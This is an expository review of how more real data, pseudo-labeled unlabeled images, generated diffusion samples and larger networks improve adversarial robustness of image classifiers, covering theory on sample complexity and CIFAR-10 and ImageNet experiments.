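# How more data, generated images and larger scale improve adversarial training

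## Adversarial training and the proof that robustness can need more data

Adversarial training is a method of making image classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately and slightly altered so that a model misclassifies them. The change is often too small for a person to notice. To measure resistance, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. In most of the work described here, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. This is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest single change. Much of the method's measured progress since 2018 has come from using more training images, real or generated, and larger networks.

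Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. E is the average over images, and ε is the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network.

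Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget. It then repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. For training on CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of 2/255 each, updated the weights on the resulting images, and computed a new attack each time an image was used again.

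Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into images that the model gets wrong anyway and images that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The TRADES loss is accordingly the sum of two terms, the ordinary loss on the clean image and a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions for the clean image and its attacked version. The penalty doesn't use the label. A tuning parameter sets the balance between the two terms.

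The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The networks are usually WideResNets, which are convolutional networks with many more channels per layer than a standard ResNet. WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and ten times the basic width.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so robust accuracy depends on the attack used. The same CIFAR-10 network, from Mądry and colleagues, scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A ten-point difference between two published figures may therefore come entirely from the attacks. To address this problem, *Reliable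 evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

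### The gap between training and test images

In 2018 the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) investigated why it wasn't higher. They trained a wide residual network against PGD and tracked its accuracy on attacked training and test images. The network classified almost all the training images correctly, even when they were attacked. Its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower, although its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%.

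The failure on new images is puzzling because the network resisted the attack on nearly every training image. That rules out the two most obvious explanations, that the network lacked capacity or that the optimiser failed to find suitable weights. Convolutional networks with good settings seldom overfit this badly on standard vision tasks, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave about 90% accuracy under attack with only a small gap between training and test images.

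A related effect is robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy is still rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, against ten steps of PGD at 8/255, their model's robust test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%. Stopping early avoids this drop, and on CIFAR-10 it let plain PGD training match the published result of TRADES. Of the other remedies the paper tested, only semi-supervised training with additional images could beat early stopping, and then only at selected points in training. Generated images later removed the effect altogether. But early stopping still left more than four in ten attacked test images misclassified,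 so robust overfitting explains only part of the shortfall.

### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 training images might be enough for ordinary accuracy but too few for robust accuracy. To make the idea precise, they replaced images with an artificial problem simple enough for proofs and studied its sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

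Each example in this problem is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, labeled +1 and −1. The mean of the first class is a vector θ* whose entries have a typical size of 1, and the mean of the second is −θ*. An example is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The interesting case is when σ is of order d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in any one coordinate is then much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine evidence from all the coordinates.

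One training example is enough to give a classifier with at most 1% error, with high probability. The example multiplied by its label serves as a weight vector w, and the classifier labels a new example by the sign of its inner product with w. The signal contributes about d to this inner product, and the noise contributes about σ²√d. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), the noise is a small fraction of the signal.

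An attacker who can shift each coordinate by ε does the most damage by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight. Each shift then lowers the score by ε times the size of that weight, and these reductions add up, whereas random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel. The weights came from a single noisy example, so their typical size is σ, and nearly all of that is error. The errors average out on unperturbed inputs, but the attack makes them all lower the score. The total damage is therefore about ε·σ·d, or ε·d^(5/4), against a margin of about d, so the attack succeeds once ε is much larger than d^(−1/4).

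Averaging n examples shrinks those errors, reducing the noise in each weight to σ/√n and the damage to ε·σ·d/√n. The damage is smaller than the margin once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form. For budgets up to 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability.

The main result is a nearly matching lower bound. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm, linear or not and however much computation it uses, has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as giving every input the same label.

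The proof treats θ* as random and considers the best estimate of it from n examples. This estimate is a vector, and when n is small all its entries are smaller than ε in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract the whole estimate from each example of the first class and add it to each example of the second. Given only the training data, the two classes now have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no rule learned from that data can separate them. The log d appears because even the largest of the estimate's d random entries must be smaller than ε. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, because one fixed shift per class defeats all of them. Permanently shifting the test distribution in the same way would have the same effect.

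How many examples is that in practice? Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restated the bounds with explicit constants, and proved that the additional examples need no labels. In their version n₀ is the number of examples that suffices for a modest ordinary accuracy (an expected error of at most one third). Every algorithm fails if

n ≤ n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 log d),

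and for large d the simple averaging rule reaches a robust error of at most 0.1% if

n ≥ n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀).

With n₀ = 1, ε = 0.4 and natural logarithms, the lower bound can be worked out for real image sizes. This ε is on a scale where the entries of the class mean have size 1, so it has no direct relation to 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At that dimension ε²√d is 8.87 and 8 log d is 64.2, so the lower bound is about 0.14 examples. For a 224 × 224 colour image, with 150,528 values, it is 0.65. Neither result is informative, because learning always takes at least one example. At d = 10⁸, the size of a colour image with some 5,800 pixels on each side, the theorem requires at least 11 examples, while 6,400 suffice, so the two bounds differ by a factor of almost 600.

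The theorem therefore shows how the need for data grows with d, but not how many images CIFAR-10 should have. Doubling an image's height and width multiplies d by four, which doubles the number of examples that suffice for robustness, while one example is still enough for the ordinary task.

### Binary data and the subsampling experiments

The size of the gap depends on the distribution of the data, which Schmidt and colleagues showed with a second artificial problem, the Bernoulli model. Every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class vector with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). As in the Gaussian model, each coordinate is only weakly informative, and one example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. Linear classifiers also need many more examples to be robust, much as they do in the Gaussian model. At the perturbation budgets where they can be robust at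 all, they need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

A slightly different classifier needs no extra data to be robust. Before classifying, it replaces every nonnegative value with +1 and every negative value with −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change a coordinate's sign, so this thresholding step restores the original input exactly. One example is then enough for a robust error of 1% as well. The two artificial problems are equally easy for ordinary learning, but robust learning needs about √d times as many examples on one as on the other.

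MNIST images are nearly black and white, much like data from the Bernoulli model, so Schmidt and colleagues tested the theory by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. Against a budget of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, it achieved nearly the best robustness known at the time, with no other change to the architecture or the training algorithm. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. This is fairly good evidence that the theory describes a real effect, because it predicted both results. It is also a reason to discount early defences that had been shown to work mainly on MNIST.

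The more direct experiment varied the amount of data. The team drew nested, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images). They trained networks on each subset with PGD, using 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two, and tested every network against 20-step PGD. For each subset size and test budget, they kept the best result across several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes, so that the results would reflect the dataset more than any one model.

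On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN gives the clearest evidence because it is large enough for the curves to flatten, and clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy needed. On CIFAR-10, no known method at the time exceeded 50% robust accuracy even against a mild attack, so the experiment could show that robust accuracy lagged but not what level it would eventually reach. Schmidt and colleagues fitted no formula to their curves, which leaves open how much a tenfold increase in data would improve robust accuracy. Their inference that CIFAR-10 "may not be large enough" for robust training of a standard network was a conjecture in 2018.

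### How far the argument reaches

Schmidt and colleagues named two of several reasons why the result for the Gaussian model might not hold for photographs. Real images may be less noisy, relative to the differences between classes, than the model assumes. The lower bound also applies to algorithms that must work for most possible values of θ*. An algorithm with good prior knowledge of what images look like could need less data, and a convolutional architecture already contains some of this knowledge. Later theory still relies largely on similar models. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on data and robustness and found that most of the formal results rest on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still relies on the same Gaussian theorem for its argument.

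More data can also do harm. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied how the loss on clean test data changes as the training set grows, using a Gaussian mixture much like the one above, a linear loss and weights of limited size. The result depended on how the budget ε compared with the signal μ, the size of the class mean in each coordinate. When ε was small, every additional example lowered the loss. When ε was somewhat below μ, the loss fell, rose and fell again, and the rising stretch became arbitrarily long as ε approached μ. When ε was at or above μ, more data always raised the loss from some point on.

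The formula for the trained weights explains the last case. In a coordinate where the class mean μ is positive, robust training gives the weight the correct sign if the average of the training data exceeds ε, and the wrong sign if the average lies between 0 and ε. As the training set grows, the average converges to μ. If μ is smaller than ε, more data therefore makes the wrong sign more likely, whereas the average of a small sample sometimes exceeds ε by chance.

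Min and colleagues measured performance on clean data, so their result concerns the clean accuracy lost to robust training and doesn't show what happens to robust accuracy. The worst case requires an attacker who can move an example by as much as the class mean itself, and the robust task hardly makes sense against such an attacker. But in their simulation of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, more data raised the clean loss even when the attacker's budget was 0.7 and the signal was 1. None of their experiments used images or neural networks. An earlier paper from the same group, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), proved that more data can also widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one. It is therefore unsafe to assume that clean accuracy will catch up as the dataset grows.

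The newest results, by contrast, suggest that in a certain sense robustness need not require more data. They come from the theory of PAC learning, which studies how many examples are enough to learn with a given family of classifiers, whatever the distribution of the data. For ordinary learning, this number depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that if some classifier in the family makes no robust errors, robust learning needs a number of examples only proportional to the VC dimension. The best earlier bound was exponential in the VC dimension. A month later Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtained the same rate by another method and extended it to the case where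 no classifier in the family is perfect. Up to constant factors, their rates equal those of ordinary learning for every set of perturbations.

This is consistent with the Gaussian theorem because PAC theory compares worst cases, and the worst distribution for ordinary learning is as demanding as the worst one for robust learning. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, both require on the order of d examples. The Gaussian mixture is an easy distribution, where the ordinary task takes one example and the robust task about √d, both well below d. Whether photographs behave like the easy distribution or the hard one has to be tested empirically.

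Unlike plain adversarial training, the 2026 algorithms behind the new proofs train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and let them vote. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had earlier proved that, for some families with a VC dimension of 1, no algorithm that must return a single member of the family can learn robustly. A single classifier fails on an image if any permitted perturbation fools it, but different classifiers may have different weak spots. To defeat the vote, an attacker has to find one perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers at once.

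Learning from less data can require much more computation. Montasser proved that for some families of classifiers, the learner must train a number of classifiers exponential in the VC dimension, and that with fewer it can fail no matter how many examples it has. Settling for a weaker goal can also reduce the data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a case in which resisting all but a tiny fraction of perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would improve robust accuracy on real data. If it did, part of the shortfall that Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 would come from the training rule rather than the number of images.

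## Experiments that add real images and enlarge the network

The obvious way to test whether CIFAR-10 is too small for robust training is to add images and see whether robust accuracy rises. But people labeled the original images by hand, and labeling more that way would be expensive. In 2019, four groups independently proposed that the additional images might not need labels.

### Why the extra images need no labels

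A robust classifier's prediction must be correct and must stay the same under any perturbation within the budget. Checking correctness requires a label, but checking stability does not. The penalty in TRADES, for example, measures stability without labels. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 already gives about 96% clean accuracy, so a classifier trained on the labeled images mainly lacks stability.

Carmon and colleagues proved that in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, every example beyond the n₀ needed for modest ordinary accuracy can be unlabeled. Their procedure averages the n₀ labeled examples into a simple classifier, uses it to guess the label of every unlabeled example, and then averages the unlabeled examples, each multiplied by its guessed label. When ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough, the resulting classifier has a robust error of at most 0.1% if the number ñ of unlabeled examples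 satisfies

ñ ≥ n₀ · 288ε²√(d/n₀).

The bound for labeled examples has the same form, with 4 in place of 288. Doing without labels therefore increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, regardless of d.

The procedure tolerates wrong guesses because correct guesses outnumber them. Each example with a correct guess adds the class mean to the sum, and each one with a wrong guess subtracts it. The first classifier is right about two times in three or better, so at least a sixth of the class mean remains in the average with high probability, while the noise shrinks as ñ grows. Wrong guesses shorten the final weight vector, but this doesn't change the predictions, because a linear classifier uses only the sign of an inner product.

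Irrelevant examples do more harm. If only a fraction α of the unlabeled examples are relevant, the total number required grows by a factor of 1/α², so the procedure needs four times as many examples when half are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues also proved that the procedure fails if the number falls below a constant multiple of this bound.

### Robust self-training on CIFAR-10

The version for neural networks, called robust self-training, has three steps. Carmon and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, without any attacks. They then used it to give each unlabeled image a pseudo-label, the class with the highest predicted probability. Finally, they trained a new network on all the images with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as correct. An ordinary classifier is better for labeling because it makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images than a robust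 one.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures that its creators had gathered by entering nouns into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of it. Most of the collection shows nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the team trained a selection network to recognise those classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They removed near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images, which would have inflated test accuracy, and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class, for a total of 500,000 new images, ten times the original training set. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed something else.

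With these images, a WRN-28-10 reached 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest attack the team tried, a PGD attack tuned against their own model. The published TRADES model, although slightly larger, scored 55.4% under the same attack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. AutoAttack later lowered the new model's robust accuracy to 59.5%, but the extra images still improved robustness under stronger attacks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 using TRADES and measured 51.9% without the extra images and 59.5% with them, under a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

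Two further results from Carmon and colleagues support the explanation that robust training in particular lacked data. Ordinary training with the same 500,000 images raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%, and robust accuracy was zero. The images also stopped the robust overfitting that the team saw without them.

The team also tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A theorem then gives a distance within which no attack can change that answer, up to a small statistical error. At a budget of 2/255, adding the unlabeled images raised the share of test images with a correct and guaranteed answer from 58.6% to 63.8%, a gain that doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

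### How much the labels and the choice of images matter

SVHN's 531,000 extra training images come with true labels, so Carmon and colleagues could remove the labels and directly test how much they matter. At a budget of 4/255, training on the 73,000 core images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the images. This was a fairly easy test of pseudo-labels, though, because the extra images are simple to classify and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

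On CIFAR-10 the team discarded most of the original labels to make the labeling harder. With a pseudo-labeling classifier trained on 8,000 labels, the final network still matched the best robust accuracy achieved using all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000 labels, robust accuracy was about two points lower. These figures somewhat understate the need for labels, because the network that selected the 500,000 images was trained on all of CIFAR-10.

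Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, reached much the same conclusions at the same time. They proved that in Schmidt and colleagues' version of the Gaussian model, a single labeled example is enough if there are on the order of ε²√d unlabeled ones. On CIFAR-10, training on 4,000 labeled images alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabeled images raised this to 54.1%, and true labels for those images would have added only 1.4 points.

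When they also replaced half of the pseudo-labels with random wrong classes, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points. When the pseudo-labels came from a classifier that was wrong on 48% of images, the robust network was still 6.3 points better than the best one trained without the unlabeled images. Ordinary training on such pseudo-labels lost much more accuracy, about 0.8 points for each additional point of label error. These results are the best evidence that the network learns more about stability than about the classes from the extra images, since it can still learn where its predictions need to be stable from an image with the wrong label.

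The choice of images mattered more than the labels. When Carmon and colleagues replaced the selected images with random ones from Tiny Images, the gain almost disappeared, although robust accuracy didn't fall. A half-and-half mixture of selected and random images still gave a clear improvement, and a set with 80% selected images did about as well as the fully selected one. Similarly, in Uesato and colleagues' experiment with 4,000 labels, 32,000 unlabeled images from Tiny Images gave 48.6%, against 54.1% for the same number from CIFAR-10 itself. The new images evidently have to resemble those in the test set to help.

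Uesato and colleagues had more mixed results with the full set of CIFAR-10 labels. They added 200,000 selected images and trained a network of the same depth as the published TRADES model. Its robust accuracy was 5.1 points higher than that of TRADES under the 20-step attack, but only 0.8 points higher under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn. Deepening the network from 34 layers to 106 raised robust accuracy under MultiTargeted to 56.3%, compared with 52.6% for TRADES. With 500,000 extra images, the 34-layer network reached only 49.0%, which was worse than with none.

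Uesato and colleagues blamed the less relevant images in the larger set, but these can't be the whole explanation, because Carmon and colleagues gained seven points from a set of the same size and origin. The two groups selected their images differently and used different training settings. Uesato and colleagues also saw low robust accuracy even on the training images when the dataset was large, which suggests that their smaller networks lacked the capacity or training time to fit it.

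### Separating the images from the rest of the recipe

By 2020, the best robust models differed in so many ways that it was unclear which changes mattered. To find out, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 models on CIFAR-10, usually changing one thing at a time. Their baseline was a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training. Over ten runs, it averaged 50.8% robust accuracy without extra images and 58.4% with the 500,000 extra images from Carmon and colleagues. Repeated runs varied by about a quarter of a percentage point, so differences smaller than that mean little.

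To test the effect of quantity, Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection from Tiny Images with a new classifier and kept the top 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million images. Robust accuracy was 57.3%, 59.1% and 58.9%, respectively. They suggest that the added images were less relevant, which is plausible because each larger set includes images that the classifier ranked lower. But the 0.2-point drop is within the variation between runs, so the experiment shows that accuracy levelled off, not that it declined.

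The levelling off depends on how often the network trains on the new images. In these runs, half of each training batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the extra images. When Gowal and colleagues changed the proportions to 30% and 70%, the million-image set gained 1.3 points, compared with about 1 point for the original 500,000. They didn't report the same adjustment for their own 500,000 images, so the larger set may be slightly better when used well. Better selection also helped. With 500,000 images and equal proportions, their set beat the one from Carmon and colleagues by 0.7 points.

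Larger networks also helped, with or without extra images. Going from 28 to 46 layers at the baseline width added 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.0 with the extra images. Doubling the width at 28 layers added 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.5 with the extra images. For similar training time, adding depth helped more than adding width. A WRN-46-15 scored 1.0 points higher than a WRN-28-20 without extra images and 0.7 points higher with them.

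Two changes that required less computation had effects of about the same size. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it for testing. It added about 1.4 points without extra images and 0.7 with them, partly because the averaged network held its best accuracy for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less. Replacing the usual ReLU activation, the function that each unit applies to its input, with a smoother one called SiLU added 0.6 points without extra images and 1.1 with them. Two other smooth functions, softplus and ELU, did worse than ReLU, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the gain.

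None of these changes had nearly as large an effect as the images. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for some of the networks Gowal and colleagues trained.

| Network and recipe | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, baseline | 50.8% | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| WRN-28-20, baseline | 51.8% | 59.9% | 8.1 |
| WRN-46-10, baseline | 52.0% | 59.4% | 7.4 |
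| WRN-46-20, baseline | 53.2% | 61.1% | 7.9 |
| WRN-70-16, final recipe | 57.2% | 65.9% | 8.7 |

The first and last rows differ in more than network size, so comparing them can't show whether a larger network makes better use of extra data. The final recipe also switched to the TRADES loss, weight averaging and SiLU, and its version with extra images had its own learning-rate schedule, the 30:70 proportions and better-selected images. When Gowal and colleagues trained their final model on the images from Carmon and colleagues instead, it reached 65.1%, 7.9 points more than its counterpart without extra data under the same attacks. The baseline gained almost as much, 7.6 points, so most of the large model's apparent advantage seems to come from the choice of images.

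The experiments that changed only depth and width are a better guide. Across twelve network sizes, the extra images added between 7.3 and 8.5 points. The four narrowest networks gained a little less than the other eight, but the gain didn't otherwise grow with size. The effects of extra images and network size are therefore roughly additive in this range.

Network size still made a difference on its own. With the extra images and the final recipe, a WRN-28-10 reached 62.8%, about three points less than the WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many parameters. But the larger network takes far more computation to train, and these experiments weren't designed to find the best network for a fixed amount of computation.

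### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

All of these CIFAR-10 experiments relied on Tiny Images, a collection that is no longer available. Research by Abeba Birhane, then a PhD candidate in Dublin, found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that it also contained pornographic pictures, some taken without consent. The collection's creators took it offline in the summer of 2020, apologised, and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

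They blamed the automated collection process, which had taken its search terms from WordNet, a database of English words, without anyone checking them. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said they couldn't clean the dataset because it held 80 million images, and people often can't tell what a picture shows at 32 × 32 pixels. Gowal and colleagues still used the images in their paper later that year. The withdrawal gave researchers a practical reason to look for a replacement, and they soon found one in generated images.

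### Larger images and web-scale datasets

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and Tiny Images had few relevant pictures left to add. The largest experiment with real images so far avoids both limits. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues introduced AdvXL, a method for adversarial training on more than a billion web images. They tested it with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes.

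Adversarial training at this scale would normally require too much computation, since every attack step adds another pass through the network. Wang and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. The first and much longer stage used shrunken images and attacks of only one or two steps. The second restored the full resolution and used three attack steps. In a trial on ImageNet-1K, shrinking the images in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the team trained the network to match each attacked image to its caption, using a fixed text model.

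Their largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best was 59.6%, from a network with about 200 million parameters. The new network took about twelve times as much computation to train, and it was also more robust to types of perturbation that were absent from its training.

It is unclear how much the data contributed to the record, because the team increased network size, dataset size and training time together. Some of their smaller runs, tested with a 20-step PGD attack, separate these effects better. With the network and the number of samples processed in training fixed, adding the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K raised robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. Tripling the number of samples processed then raised it to 58.3%. More varied images therefore help even without longer training, but longer training helped more in this comparison.

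The benefit of a larger network also depended more on the data than it had on CIFAR-10. Going from the medium network to the next larger one added 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K alone but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K and longer training. A larger network may therefore help little until there is enough data to train it. The evidence is thin because it comes from single runs and the larger network was trained slightly differently, with stronger attacks in the first stage and, in one case, smaller images.

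*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 existing vision models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. None is listed as adversarially trained. The team used black-box attacks, which make no use of a model's internal workings, with no fixed budget. They shifted colours, laid geometric patterns over the images, and added noise or changes of artistic style. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change.

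On average, models with ten times as much training data had a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But models with more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59 on a logarithmic scale. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to 0.5 points, while ten times as many parameters was still associated with a reduction of 12.5 points.

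Even the smaller figure doesn't isolate the effect of data, because nobody varied the amount of data while holding everything else constant. The 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and how carefully their training images were selected. The most robust one, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million curated images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many. Among models that shared an architecture, those with more training data were almost always more robust, which suggests that the amount of data has some effect of its own. Measuring that effect under adversarial training requires controlled experiments that add images while keeping the network and training method fixed.

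## Experiments that add generated images

A generative model learns from a collection of images to produce new ones that resemble them. If it learns only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its output contains no information about the ten classes beyond what is already in those images, so it is not obvious why training a classifier on that output would help.

Adding generated examples would not help in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. The generator would estimate the class mean from the training examples and draw new examples around that estimate, so averaging them would only return the estimate. The lower bound applies to every algorithm that starts from the same n examples, including one that trains a generator first.

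On CIFAR-10, however, adding generated images has raised robust accuracy by more than six percentage points with the same network. This is probably because adversarial training of a deep network, unlike averaging in the Gaussian problem, doesn't use all the information in the 50,000 training images. Robust overfitting is a sign of this. A generator's design also builds in assumptions about how images vary, which the classifier picks up by training on the generated images.

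### Diffusion models and FID

The most useful generators have been diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to real images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and train a network to remove it. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing some noise at each step. An early version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), dates from 2020. An unconditional model generates images without a specified class, so a separate classifier has to label them. A class-conditional model takes the desired class as an input.

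The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Inception, an image classification network, converts each image into a list of features. FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features for real images (r) and generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets agree in mean and covariance.

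### Training on a generator's samples

Two 2021 papers from DeepMind established the method. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues) showed that training on DDPM samples improves robust accuracy. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues) studied when and why training on generated images works.

The method is the robust self-training of Carmon and colleagues, with generated images in place of collected ones. The team trained a generator on the CIFAR-10 training images, drew a million images from it, 100,000 per class, and gave them pseudo-labels. They then trained a robust network on both kinds of image, minimising

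α · (loss on attacked real images) + (1 − α) · (loss on attacked generated images).

The mixing factor α is the share of real images in each training batch.

Gowal and colleagues also proved that, for a network of unlimited capacity, three conditions are enough for generated images to work as well as the true distribution:

- The labeling classifier is right about every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an image that is within the perturbation budget of a realistic one but fools the labeling classifier. Such an image would give the robust network contradictory labels.
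- The generator can produce images from every part of the real distribution, however rarely.

A network with unlimited capacity can classify all the generated images correctly under attack. Since the generated images cover the real distribution, the network then classifies the real images correctly too, even if most of the generated ones are unrealistic. A network with limited capacity has less capacity left for realistic images if it must also fit unrealistic ones, so for that case the proof requires the generated distribution to match the real one.

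These conditions are idealised, and the first assumes that ordinary classification is already solved. In practice the labeling classifier was 95.7% accurate. With one that was only 74.5% accurate, a WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM samples still reached 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% without generated images.

One experiment tested whether realism matters by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the training images of each class and sampling new images from it. These images were extremely blurry, but adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real. The gain is small given that repeated runs of the baseline varied by about 0.4 points and that 80% was the best of several proportions tested. But every tested proportion of real images from 50% to 90% gave some improvement, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

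Another test used BigGAN, an older type of generator, to supply the "real" data. The training images were 99% Gaussian blur and 1% BigGAN samples. When those samples included all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17.4 points more robust than the much smaller ResNet-18. As the theory predicts, a large network can make better use of a poor generator if the generator covers the real distribution.

### Why FID is an incomplete guide

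The table compares generators on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each generator and tuned the mixing factor separately for each one. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. VDVAE compresses images into a short code and learns to reconstruct them.

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
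|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.4% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.7% |

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but its images are less useful. A generator could get a nearly perfect FID by copying its training images, but the copies would add nothing to the training data. To detect copying, the team took 10,000 samples from each generator and found each sample's nearest neighbour among equal numbers of training images, test images and other samples. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would come from each group. For DDPM, 29.3% were training images and 29.2% were test images. For StyleGAN2, the figures were 28.1% and 27.2%, which suggests slight memorisation. These differences are too small to explain a 2.6-point gap in robust accuracy with any confidence.

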